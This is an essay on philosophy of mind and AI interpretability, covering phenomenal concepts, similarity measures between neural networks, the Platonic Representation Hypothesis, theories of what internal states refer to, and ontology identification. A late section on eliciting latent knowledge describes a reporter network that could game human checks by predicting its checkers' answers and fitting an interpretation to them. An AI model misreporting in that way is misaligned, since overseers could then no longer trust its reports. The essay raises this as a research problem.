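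David Chalmers, in *Phenomenal Concepts and the Knowledge Argument*, distinguishes four ways Mary can think of the same quality. She can think of it as the quality that red things typically cause in her community, as the quality they cause in her, as "this quality" while attending to it, and through the concept she gains on seeing red. He uses a version of Frege's test to separate the last concept from the others, because Mary learns something new each time she links it to one of them. All four refer to the same quality in most people, but if someone's experiences of red and green were swapped, the first would refer to what others call the experience of red and the second to what others call the experience of green.

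Chalmers describes such differences with two functions. A concept's *epistemic intension* gives what it picks out in a scenario if that scenario turns out to be actual. Its *subjunctive intension* gives what it picks out in a scenario treated as hypothetical. Mary's four concepts have the same subjunctive intension, because they all pick out the same quality in every hypothetical scenario. Their epistemic intensions differ, because before looking she cannot rule out that red things cause some other quality. The modal criterion for properties compares subjunctive intensions and Frege's test compares epistemic intensions, so one can give "same" and the other "different" for a single pair of concepts.

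The two roles Loar had in mind are recognising a thing and theorising about it. As Polcyn presents the view, phenomenal concepts are *recognitional*, meaning that they have the form "one of that kind" and rest on an ability to sort things by perception. One person can recognise a cramp by how it feels and another can know all about muscle contractions, without either knowing that the cramp is a muscle contraction. In this example people pick out the contraction through a second property, the feeling, but Loar did not think a second property was needed. He therefore rejected what he called the *semantic premise*, that a true identity between properties can be a discovery only if at least one concept picks out its property through a contingent feature.

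### Max Black's objection

J. J. C. Smart published in 1959 an objection to physicalism that he credited to Max Black. It starts from the demand that Loar rejected, that two presentations need two properties. Block reconstructs it for the claim that a certain feeling of pain, Q, is an oscillation in the brain:

1. The identity is a discovery, so it links two different concepts.
2. Different concepts pick out their referent through different properties of it.
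3. The property M, through which the phenomenal concept picks out Q, is itself mental.
4. A physicalist must hold that M is physical too. That is another discovery, which by step 2 requires a further property, and so on.

Physicalists must then accept an endless series of such debts or admit that some property on the way is not physical.

Block replies by distinguishing two senses of "mode of presentation." The *cognitive* mode is what the thinker grasps, such as the phrase "the evening star" with its meaning. The *metaphysical* mode is the property of the referent by which the concept picks it out, such as being visible in the evening. The examples of Pierre and the astronomer show that one referent can have two cognitive modes. Step 2 also requires two metaphysical modes, which the example of the student of French makes doubtful. We could say that the cats have two further properties, being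 what he calls "chat" in the first sense and being what he calls "chat" in the second, but Block thinks we don't have to.

Block thinks the feeling of pain presents itself. When someone thinks about a pain while having it, the experience serves in the thought as a sample of the type of experience the thought is about. M is then the same as Q, so the series stops at its first step. On his account, only the scientific concept needs a further property, such as the oscillation's effects on instruments, to pick out the oscillation.

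Stephen White objected that M could not be physical, since no physical description is equivalent to "that feeling" by meaning alone. Block replies that the concept "that very wet thing" picks something out by a physical property, being covered in water, even if the person using it has never heard of hydrogen. John Perry tried to answer Black differently, with a concept like "the sensation Mary is attending to", which is neutral about whether the sensation is physical. Block thinks this changes the subject, because a being with no experiences could have that concept if attention is just a kind of information processing.

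Another of Block's examples counts against the semantic premise in general. Suppose Kripke is right that a person could not have come from a different sperm or a different egg. Then "the person who came from this sperm" and "the person who came from this egg" can each pick out George W. Bush by an essential property, and it can still be a discovery that they pick out the same man. Polcyn, who defends the premise, doubts that one kind can have two essential properties, because a contingent link between them would let the kind have one without the other. But the number two is essentially both even and prime, although other even numbers are not prime.

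Block's solution has gaps. He admits that he cannot explain why a thought that contains a sample of a cramp feeling is about the feeling and not the cramp. Papineau raises the worry that Mary can truly think "I am not now having that experience", which would be impossible if using the concept always required the experience or an imagined copy. Block allows for less basic phenomenal concepts that require only a disposition to have such an experience or copy, but he sets them aside because Black's objection concerns the basic ones.

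The corresponding question is easier for the gas networks. Network A computes temperature from the product of pressure and volume, and network B computes it from the speeds of the atoms. That product and those speeds are two further properties, both clearly physical, but they give us no reason to think the gas has two temperatures.

### Positions in a state space

Philosophers who wanted to compare concepts between brains or networks needed a basis for comparison that stays the same when the physical states carrying the concepts differ. From the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed identifying what a brain represents with a position in a *state space*, which has one axis for the activity of each neuron, or type of neuron, in a population. A colour, for example, would be a point in a space with three axes, and similar colours would be neighbouring points. Two concepts could then be more or less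 similar.

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that a position in a space means nothing without the space's axes. Two brains have different neurons, and two networks may have different numbers of units, so their spaces may share no dimensions. Matching axes by what they stand for would assume the sameness of content that positions were supposed to explain.

In 2000 Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared networks' internal spaces using the distances between points within each space. They trained small networks to name colours from measurements of reflected light, coding the inputs in several ways and varying the number of units. The distances between the same colours were highly correlated from one network to another, even though the networks' axes did not correspond.

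In an invented three-colour example of the method, network 1 has two units, network 2 has three and network 3 has one.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (1, 1) | (1, 1, 9) | 2 |
| Orange | (4, 1) | (4, 7, 15) | 1 |
| Blue | (1, 5) | (9, 5, 1) | 8 |
| Distance red–orange | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Distance red–blue | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Distance orange–blue | 5 | 15 | 7 |

In network 2, for instance, red and orange differ by 3, 6 and 6 on the three axes, so the distance between them is √(9 + 36 + 36) = 9. Every distance in network 2 is three times the one in network 1, so the two lists of distances have a correlation of exactly 1. The distances in network 3 are in the same order but in different proportions, and their correlation with those in network 1 is about 0.93.

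Comparing distances removes the need for shared axes, but someone must still know which point in one network goes with which point in the other. Laakso and Cottrell knew because they had presented the same colours to both networks. They could not have learned from the distances alone that either network represented colour.

### Measures of similarity

Researchers now make the same comparison with thousands of items. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, correlates all the pairwise distances in one system with those in the other, usually by rank. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) instead uses the inner products between items after subtracting the average. It equals 1 when one representation is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, as with networks 1 and 2.

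A third measure, *mutual k-nearest neighbours*, ignores the distances themselves. For each of *n* items one finds its *k* nearest neighbours in model A and in model B, and takes the average overlap:

S = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

With *k* = 1, networks 1 and 3 score 1, because in both, red and orange are each other's nearest neighbours and blue's nearest neighbour is red. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) rank such criteria by strength in *From Plato to Aristotle*. Networks with the same distances also have the same ordering of distances, and networks with the same ordering have the same nearest neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse.

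### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, whatever their training data. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. They gave the images to vision models and the captions to language models trained only on text, then measured how much the ten nearest neighbours of each image overlapped with those of its caption. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

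*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports an overlap of 0.135 for one pair of models, meaning that on average between one and two neighbours in ten matched. That is small in absolute terms, though chance would give about 0.01.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two ways that similarity scores can be inflated for larger models. Measures such as CKA give unrelated representations a positive score, which grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs. To correct for both, Gröger et al. shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and rescaled each score against the shuffled results. The correlation between CKA and language model ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while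 the correlation for nearest-neighbour similarity stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on a common overall geometry.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changed two things at once, because nearest-neighbour measures are local and also ignore distance. They added a measure that ignores distance but covers the whole set, and it also showed convergence. It measures the overlap between *minimum spanning trees*, the shortest networks of links that join all the items. When they also required distances to match, convergence weakened both locally and globally. Shi and colleagues then found that about 88 per cent of the links shared by the vision and language trees join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the new measure is less global than it looks.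 They also dispute the correction for depth, which turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85 in one family of language models. With fixed layers, the trend in CKA kept its sign. It is therefore still unclear whether global geometry converges.

Koepke and colleagues tested how fine-grained the agreement is by drawing neighbours from a larger set. With 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other car, in both models. In a large one, the vision model's nearest match may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest of 15 million items lie much closer than the ten nearest of a thousand. But pairs of vision models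 and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 when the set was enlarged in the same way, so the fall is not inevitable. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

Researchers also disagree about whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues found that recent language models no longer align better with vision as they improve at reasoning tasks. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) suspected that the short, noisy Wikipedia captions were responsible. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation between alignment and a test of general knowledge was 0.66, against 0.46 on Wikipedia, and it was still 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. They found no significant correlation between alignment and a test of school mathematics.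 Their results support a trend toward greater alignment, but not convergence on the same representation. On the Wikipedia set, the best match between a vision model and a language model was 0.143, compared with 0.538 between two vision models.

### Same geometry, same concept?

Two variables can have similar geometry and still track different things. For example, one variable might track the temperature of a gas while another copies the reading of a working thermometer in it. Across three records taken at 300, 350 and 400 kelvin, the distances between records are 50, 50 and 100 for both variables, so every measure above gives the pair a perfect score.

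Two concepts of the same property can also differ in geometry. A network might store the cube of the temperature, which carries the same information as the temperature. The step from 300 to 350 kelvin is then smaller than the step from 350 to 400, so a measure that compares distances will find a mismatch.

Whether similar geometry shows that two concepts are the same depends on the account of concepts. It cannot show that they have the same vehicle, because the measures deliberately ignore the axes. It is partial evidence that they have the same inferential role, because the distances show which inputs a network treats alike but not how it uses them. Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks functioned alike although their internal representations did not align. If Chalmers is right about phenomenal concepts, geometry could miss a difference entirely. He imagines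 a physical duplicate of Mary whose experiences of red and green are swapped. If the swap left all the distances between colours unchanged, the two geometries would match perfectly, although on his view the two women have different concepts.

Researchers learn more from a comparison when the items include discordant cases. For example, if the thermometer sticks at 300 for the third record, the first and third records still differ by 100 in gas temperature but by 0 in the reading.

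## What fixes the reference of an internal state

Geometry alone does not determine what a variable refers to. If *z* in the gas network refers to the temperature of the gas and not to the thermometer reading, some further fact must make this so. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) separates the theory of what a symbol means ("+" means addition) from the theory of why it means that (perhaps because a community uses it in a certain way), and he applies the same distinction to the states of brains and networks.

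Most theories of the second kind look at a state's causes, its effects, or both. Interpretability researchers already do something similar with probes and interventions. But Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use "feature" both for the component inside a model and for the property it stands for. Inspecting the weights can reveal the component, but identifying the property also requires a theory of content.

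The test cases are two versions of the gas network. In the *copying network*, *z* repeats the last thermometer reading. In the *pressure network*, *z* is computed from the product of pressure and volume.

### Information and causes

Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that a state carries the information that something is so if, given the background conditions, the state makes it certain. If every thermometer in the records works, a *z* of 300 in either network makes it certain both that the gas is at 300 kelvin and that the thermometer reads 300, so it carries both pieces of information. If a few of the records come from a thermometer stuck at 300, a *z* of 300 in the copying network guarantees only the reading, while a *z* of 400 in the pressure network guarantees only the temperature, because the stuck thermometer would still read 300.

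This gives the expected answers but doesn't explain how a representation can be false, since a state can carry the information that the gas is at 300 kelvin only if the gas is at that temperature. Dretske's remedy, as Goldstein and Levinstein describe it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, is that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period, so it can be wrong later. Jerry Fodor objected that the end of learning is an arbitrary line, and that what would have caused the state during learning matters too. Learning does have a clear end in a network, when researchers stop changing its weights. But if all the thermometers worked until then, the state carried information about both the reading and the temperature, and Dretske's remedy doesn't determine which one it represents.

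Causal theories have a similar difficulty. Suppose a state represents whatever causes it. In the copying network, a hot gas can cause a *z* of 400, and so can a broken thermometer that reads 400 in a cold gas. The state would then represent "hot gas or broken thermometer", so it could never be wrong. Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats it as a test that any good theory of representation must pass.

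Dennis Stampe proposed in 1977 that only causes operating under optimal conditions determine what a state represents. He also allowed indirect connections. A barometer reading represents a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both. By the same reasoning, a *z* that depends only on the heater's power could represent the temperature of the gas. But this account needs a standard for optimal conditions, which can depend on the network's purpose. A stuck thermometer is a fault if the network is meant to monitor the gas, but less clearly a fault if the network is meant to forecast thermometer readings.

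Fodor's own solution was *asymmetric dependence*. Zebras and cleverly painted mules both cause thoughts of zebras. On his account, the thoughts are about zebras because mules would not cause them unless zebras did, while zebras would still cause them even if mules never did.

In the copying network, the temperature affects *z* only through the reading. If researchers cut the link between the reading and *z*, the temperature no longer affects *z*. If they jam the needle instead, the temperature no longer affects the reading, but the reading still affects *z*. The temperature's effect on *z* depends on the reading's effect, but not the reverse, so this *z* refers to the reading.

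Fodor answered the objection that the same argument would make thoughts of zebras refer to patterns of light on the retina, since zebras affect people only through such patterns. He replied that no particular pattern is needed, because zebras can produce the thought through endlessly many of them. Similarly, suppose a network's state *z* draws on the pressure gauge, the heater and the thermometer, so that it still follows the temperature when any one of them fails. No single instrument is then a good candidate for what *z* is about, and the temperature is the obvious common cause.

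### The frog and the fly

*Teleosemantic* theories, which Ruth Millikan, David Papineau and Karen Neander developed, tie a state's content to its function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to survive and be copied. A heart that fails to pump still has that function. Likewise, a state whose function is to indicate something can fail to indicate it, which is how these theories allow for error.

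The standard test case is a frog. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark objects moving across its field of view. A frog with such a detector snaps at flies and also at lead pellets. Since pellets never fed any frog's ancestors, the detector doesn't have the function of indicating "fly or pellet", which avoids the crudest form of the disjunction problem.

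The internal state that leads a frog to catch a fly could represent a fly, food, or a small dark moving thing. In the ponds where frogs evolved, whatever fit one of these descriptions usually fit the others. Fodor concluded that we cannot tell which one the state represents by appealing to natural selection, because "selected for catching flies" and "selected for catching small dark things" describe the same history equally well.

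Sober, the philosopher with the triangle machine, distinguishes selecting an object from selecting *for* one of its properties. Imagine a toy that sieves balls by size, in which all the smallest balls happen to be green. The toy selects the green balls, but it selects *for* smallness, since colour has no effect on which balls get through. This distinction doesn't settle the frog case, because two of the candidate properties affected selection: being small, dark and in motion made the object trigger the detector, and being food made it nourish the frog.

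Teleosemanticists disagree about what a frog's perceptual state represents when the frog snaps at a pellet. Millikan looks at the mechanisms that use the state. Snapping and swallowing help the frog only when there is food in front of it, so the state represents food, and the frog misrepresents the pellet. Neander looks at what the detector has the function of responding to. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe her view, toads' perceptual states represent small, dark, moving objects, so a toad that sees a pellet perceives it correctly but gets no food.

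### What training selects

In a network, training takes the place of natural selection. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that the two are similar enough for teleosemantics to apply to networks, because weights that reduce error persist, just as traits that improve fitness do. Changes to weights aren't random as mutations are, but they think this difference is irrelevant, since both processes let us distinguish normal from abnormal functioning.

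This may well be right, but it raises the same problem as the frog. On a view like Neander's, *z* in the copying network has the function of responding to the reading, so it refers to the reading. On a view like Millikan's, what *z* refers to depends on how the later layers use it. If they use *z* to forecast the push on the piston, they succeed when *z* matches the temperature of the gas, so *z* refers to temperature and is wrong when the thermometer sticks. If they only forecast the next reading, *z* refers to the reading. The network computes *z* the same way in both cases.

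A small calculation shows how little training may settle. Let *r* be the thermometer reading and *q* the temperature worked out from pressure and volume, and let the network compute

z = a·r + b·q

where *a* and *b* are weights that training adjusts. Take the error to be ½(z − T)², where T is the value that would make the forecast correct. Each step of training changes *a* in proportion to (T − z)·r and *b* in proportion to (T − z)·q. If every thermometer works, *r* and *q* are equal, so *a* and *b* always change by the same amount. Training stops when a + b = 1, and the difference between the two weights remains whatever it was at the start.

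| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights before training (a, b) | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5 |
| Weights after training (a, b) | 0.7, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| *z* with gas at 400 K, thermometer working | 400 | 400 |
| *z* with gas at 400 K, thermometer stuck at 300 | 330 | 370 |

Both networks were trained on the same records and have perfect scores. They respond differently to a stuck thermometer only because they started from different random weights. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) makes the general point that external factors do not fully determine a network's final state, because it also depends on the random starting point. This is a difficulty for teleosemantics because training selected only for a + b. It did not favour following the gas over following the thermometer, and a *z* of 330 follows neither.

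Making representation depend on history raises another problem. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, an exact physical duplicate of a person that forms by chance and so has no evolutionary past. On a strict teleosemantic view, Swampman's states represent nothing. The equivalent for neural networks is a file of random numbers that happens to match a trained network's weights. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea loosened the historical requirement by allowing functions to come from learning, or from contributing to a system's own persistence, as well as from evolution. Trained networks easily meet this looser requirement, and even Swampman may come to meet it after a while.

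It is harder to say when a network's state first acquires content. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains the content of states in a system that already uses them, and that a teleosemantic account of how representation began presupposes such a system. Early in training, no later layer uses *z* in a settled way, so there may not yet be an answer to what *z* represents.

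### Structure and role

According to structural theories, internal states represent things partly because the relations among the states match the relations among the things, as distances on a map match distances in a town. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested for such a match in GPT-3, a language model trained only on text. After they prompted it with examples that paired names of red shades with numerical colour values, it could assign values to names of blue shades. Goldstein and Levinstein take this as evidence that the model's colour concepts stand in the right relations to one another, but they accept that these relations do not determine what the concepts refer to, since several sets of physical properties can share the same structure.

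The mathematician Max Newman made that objection in its most general form in 1928. If a theory specifies only that relations with a certain structure exist among some things, then any collection with enough members satisfies it, because one can always define relations with that structure. Søgaard replies that in a language model, the model's own distance measure fixes the relevant relation. This answers half the objection, but someone still has to choose the relation in the world that those distances match.

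Shea narrows that choice by requiring the correspondence to be *exploitable*. The system must be sensitive to the relation among its states, and the matching relation in the world must matter to what the system does. Søgaard also cites Shea's further condition that the correspondence must directly explain the system's success, and Frances Egan's complaint that what counts as a direct explanation may depend on the explainer's interests. In the gas network, the order of *z*'s values matches the order of both the temperatures and the readings. If the network forecasts the push on the piston, only the temperatures explain its success, so Shea's condition sensibly selects them.

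On inferential-role theories, what a state refers to depends on how it is used in reasoning. The pressure network multiplies *z* by a constant and divides by the volume to predict the pressure. This inference is always correct if *z* refers to temperature, but if *z* refers to the thermometer reading, it is correct only while the thermometer works. With a different constant, the inference is also always correct if *z* refers to mean molecular energy, so it doesn't determine which of the two *z* refers to. Chalmers reports a widespread view that theories based on use leave many such indeterminacies. Theories based on information explain perception well but abstract concepts such as democracy badly, so many philosophers now combine the two kinds of theory.

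### Borrowed reference

People can also refer to things they know almost nothing about. In one of Kripke's examples, someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb still refers to Einstein when using his name. The belief is false, but the speaker got the name through a chain of other speakers that goes back to Einstein.

Steffen Koch argues that language models join such chains through the text they learn from. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue similarly that the words in that text have a history of use and are not just shapes. If so, a language model's word "temperature" refers to temperature even if everything the model writes about temperature is wrong.

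*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's version because training uses text as data about which words follow which, as someone might count how often "and" occurs in Kant's works without caring what Kant meant. The essay's evidence includes ChatGPT's own account of how it works, which is weak support because the model has no special access to its training. The essay still holds that a language model's sentences have truth-values, which they get from its designers' intentions, just as a thermostat that displays "70.3 F" displays a truth because its designers built it to.

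Neither idea helps much to explain what *z* refers to. The gas network receives numbers without the column heading, so no chain of speakers links it to the word "temperature". Its designers wanted good forecasts and had no intentions about *z*. The researchers write "temperature" beside *z*, and that word refers to temperature because they speak English, but this doesn't show what *z* itself refers to. Even in a language model, a chain of use attaches to a word, so a direction that becomes active for "temperature", "fever" and "thermostat" would be linked to three separate chains.

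### Gavagai and three vessels

W. V. Quine doubted the assumption, shared by the theories so far, that there is a right answer to find. In *Word and Object* (1960) he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs by. The obvious translation is "rabbit", but the speakers would say "gavagai" on exactly the same occasions if they meant undetached parts of a rabbit or a brief stage in a rabbit's history, because both are present wherever a rabbit is.

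To find out whether "gavagai" means rabbit or rabbit parts, the linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. But she must first have translated "the same as", and a speaker who means rabbit parts might use that phrase for "belongs to the same animal as". She can make the answers to any such question fit any of the candidate translations by changing how she translates other words. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct. The same problem arises for an image network with a unit that responds to rabbits. Showing the network more pictures will not settle whether the unit represents rabbits or rabbit parts, because every picture of a rabbit also contains rabbit parts.

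Hilary Putnam's *permutation argument* can be illustrated with three vessels of gas, with A at 500 kelvin, B at 400 and C at 300. A small language has a name for each vessel, the word "hot" for anything above 350 kelvin, and the phrase "hotter than". We then map A to B, B to C and C to A, and change what each expression refers to accordingly.

| Expression | Usual reference | Permuted reference |
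|---|---|---|
| "a" | A | B |
| "b" | B | C |
| "c" | C | A |
| "hot" | A, B | B, C |
| "hotter than" | A to B, A to C, B to C | B to C, B to A, C to A |

"*a* is hot" was true because A was among the hot things. It is still true because "*a*" now refers to B, which is on the new list. "*c* is hot" was false and is still false because "*c*" now refers to A, which is not on the new list, although it is the hottest of the three vessels. "*a* is hotter than *c*" is still true because it is now about B and A, and that pair is on the new list for "hotter than". General sentences also keep their truth values. For example, "everything hot is hotter than something" is still true.

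The construction works for any language of this kind and any number of objects. A thing is in the old extension of a word exactly when its replacement is in the new one, so every sentence keeps its truth-value. *Structure and Categoricity* (2015) describes the general method, called "push-through". Putnam also permuted the objects separately in each possible situation, so even knowing every sentence's truth-value in every possible situation does not settle what the words refer to. The *discordant cases* that separate temperature from a thermometer reading cannot separate these interpretations, because no sentence is true on one and false on the other.

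### A reporter that makes the answers true

The argument has a practical counterpart in proposals to train a second network, a *reporter*, to read the first network's activations and answer questions about them in English. The aim is to recover information that the first network has computed but does not output, which AI safety researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. People check the reporter's answers, and training rewards the reporter for agreeing with them.

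Training a reporter on human answers resembles the search for an interpretation in logic. The human answers are a set of sentences, the network's internal states are the objects, and the reporter is a dictionary that connects the two. Training favours any dictionary that makes the human answers true. Many dictionaries can do this, and the right one may not be among them.

Suppose a network contains two variables, one that follows the temperature of the gas and one that copies the thermometer reading. The people who check the answers trust the thermometer, so when it sticks at 300 kelvin they mark "The gas is at 300 kelvin" as correct. A reporter whose dictionary connects "temperature" with the first variable is then marked wrong, while one whose dictionary connects it with the second is marked right. The second reporter is in a sense honest, because it accurately reports the network's states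 given what its words stand for, but its word "temperature" stands for the thermometer reading, while people think it stands for the temperature of the gas.

A simple dictionary can also fit the checked answers by accident. Suppose the reporter's answer is a single number, *w·h*, where *h* is the list of the network's activations and *w* is a list of learned weights. With 4,000 activations and 1,000 checked answers, there are 1,000 equations in 4,000 unknown weights. Unless the activations are redundant, exact solutions exist for *any* set of answers, including random ones, and they fill a space of 3,000 dimensions. With 100,000 answers, the equations far outnumber the weights, which rules out most accidental solutions.

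More answers and a penalty for complexity therefore help against accidents. They help less against a reporter that predicts what its human teachers would say and then constructs an interpretation to suit. Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has some interpretation that makes it true, and logicians have general methods for building one. The theorem does not show that ordinary training would find a reporter of this kind, which would have to do a good deal of extra work. It shows that requiring the answers to be true on *some* interpretation is no safeguard, and so researchers must find a way to require the intended one. (Causal abstraction, a method for matching networks to algorithms, has a similar triviality result.)

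### Causes, natural properties and training history

A natural reply to Putnam is that reference has to be consistent with causal relations. Suppose sensors on the three vessels feed a network that has one internal state for each vessel. Under the permuted interpretation, state *a* refers to vessel B. But heating A changes *a*, and heating B does not.

Putnam answered that "reference respects causes" is one more sentence, and that the permutation can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. *Einleitung* (2025), a German introduction to a collection of Putnam's essays, presents this as an infinite regress, because any theory brought in to fix the interpretation has several interpretations itself. Defenders of causal constraints reply that he has misread the proposal, which is that causation itself fixes reference, not a statement about causation. According to *Structure and Categoricity*,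 if causation does fix reference, the permuted reading is a misinterpretation.

That reply seems right for the vessels, and researchers can apply it by heating vessel B and seeing what happens. But the causal constraint can distinguish candidate referents only where they differ causally. In the copying network, temperature affects *z* through the thermometer reading, so both are causes of *z*. A rabbit and its undetached parts reflect the same light, so that light can't determine which of them a state refers to.

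David Lewis proposed that a correct interpretation must fit how people use their words and, among the interpretations that fit, should assign the more natural properties. Philosophers call this constraint *reference magnetism*. Some properties are more natural than others, in that they mark real similarities between things and appear in the laws of nature. In the permuted language, "hot" applies to the vessels at 400 and 300 kelvin but not to the one at 500, which is not a natural way to group them. Like the causal theorists, Lewis answered the charge of adding more theory by saying that the properties have to *be* natural, whatever anyone says about them.

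Rabbits are plausibly more natural than undetached rabbit parts, so magnetism handles Quine's case better than causation does. It favours temperature as the referent of *z* over the state of a particular instrument. That seems right when *z* draws on several instruments, but it seems wrong for the copying network, where naturalness would have to outweigh the fact that *z* repeats the thermometer. Lewis left open how to weigh naturalness against use. Magnetism also does not settle whether *z* refers to temperature or to mean molecular energy in a gas, since both appear in good physics. And training does not inherently favour properties that are natural in Lewis's sense. In the calculation above, the random starting weights determined how far *z* followed the gas.

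Training history is easier to study than evolution, because researchers can save the weights at every stage and look for when *z* first appeared and which records shaped it. In human language, such facts can fix what a name refers to. The name "Neptune" still refers to that planet because astronomers gave it that name in 1846. If researchers followed each internal state from its first appearance, they could use an interpretation from an early, simple stage to guide later ones.

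How much the training history reveals depends on what was in the records. In the calculation with weights *a* and *b*, the history doesn't show whether *z* tracks the thermometer reading *r* or the gas temperature *q*, because the two never differed. Suppose we add records with a stuck thermometer, where *r* is 300 and *q* is 400. If the network has to forecast the push on the piston, *z* should be 400 for these records. Only *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 fit both kinds of record, so training pushes *z* towards tracking the gas temperature. If the network has to forecast the next thermometer reading, *z* should be 300, and only *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 fit.

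In these cases the training history settles what *z* refers to, and different theories agree on the answer. With a = 0, *z* carries information about the gas, responds to it, and does so because following the gas reduced the error. Training records can therefore settle the reference only if the candidates disagree in some of them and the target differs between the candidates, but a few such records can be enough.

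### Recent positions on language models

Philosophers have recently applied most of these theories to language models. Søgaard sorts the literature into five positions and adds his own. He distinguishes *inferential semantics*, which concerns relations between pieces of text, from *referential semantics*, which concerns relations between text and the world.

| Position | Inferential semantics | Referential semantics |
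|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | No |
| 3 | Yes | Yes, because internal structure matches the world |
| 4 | Yes | Yes, through chains of communication |
| 5 | Yes | Only in chatbots, through human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | Yes | Yes, through both internal structure and external chains |

As evidence for internal structure, he cites researchers who matched words across languages without a dictionary, by comparing the geometry of separately trained models. He thinks this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations between words. He calls the result *weak* referential semantics, because the match is with another representation and not with the world. The qualification matters because a second gas network trained on the same faulty thermometer would match the first perfectly.

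Patrick Butlin defends the fifth position, and Søgaard reads Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) as defending it too. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they argue that some language models have states with the right causal and historical relations to the world, particularly models that developers have adjusted using people's ratings of their answers. They also deny that a model needs a camera or a body for this. Søgaard objects that the adjustment might happen to change nothing. The files from before and after it would then be identical, but on this view only one would refer, and people could go on copying both.

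Søgaard finds this absurd, but anyone who thinks that history matters to reference already accepts something like it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a photograph of an identical twin, which shows only that twin, even if it closely resembles both. Søgaard's stronger point is that chains of communication are too easy to join. A network that has learned only that capital letters tend to follow full stops is at the end of the same chains as a good network.

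Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation: carrying information, having effects on behaviour, supporting sensible reasoning, matching the structure of the world, and resulting from selection. They do not choose between theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes read the state of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent, and when the researchers altered those activations, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board.

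Goldstein and Levinstein respond to the objection that language models have never met a cat by arguing that cats cause text about cats, which in turn shapes the models. This supports the claim that the models represent *something*, but it is less helpful for determining what they represent. The causal chain from cats to the model runs through the text, just as the chain from the gas to the copying network runs through the thermometer. Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that interesting questions remain about what in the world the models represent.

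Chalmers starts from a problem that Lewis set in 1974, which is to work out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Researchers have nearly all the facts about a network's computations. Chalmers proposes *thought logging*, a system that would use those facts and relevant facts about the environment to list what the network believes and aims at over time. He thinks a complete theory of content would make this possible in principle, but he admits that nobody has one. The facts about the environment are essential for the gas network, because its computations are the same whether or not the thermometer is stuck.

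In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) thinks the debate wrongly treats reference as a single link from a word to a thing. Rhee proposes that a speaker refers through a *referential profile*, a set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and habits of correction that converge on the same thing. We have no access to other people's private associations, so we judge whether they are referring to Paris by how they distinguish it from Paris, Texas, answer questions about it and accept corrections. On this view, language models have at most a derivative form of reference, which training extracts from the traces of such profiles in human text.

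Convergence fits the gas network better than most rival ideas do. A *z* that draws on the pressure, the heater and the thermometer, and recovers when one of them fails, has several routes to the temperature, while the copying network has only one, which ends at the instrument. But Rhee doesn't say how many routes are enough, or what a state refers to when they disagree. The routes can also converge on more than one thing, since every instrument that leads to the temperature of the argon leads equally to the mean energy of its atoms.

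## Ontology identification

A wrong label on an internal variable matters more when a system pursues a goal, because someone has to connect the words of the goal to something in the system's model of the world. A model's *ontology* is the set of things and properties it treats the world as containing. Ontology identification means finding which of these correspond to something people can name. It is hardest when the model's ontology changes after people state the goal.

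### The diamond maximizer

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article on an AI alignment wiki, introduces the problem with an imaginary agent that tries to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The amount of diamond has an unusually clear definition, which is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent has unlimited computing power, but its programmers still have to write a rule that finds diamond in its model of the world.

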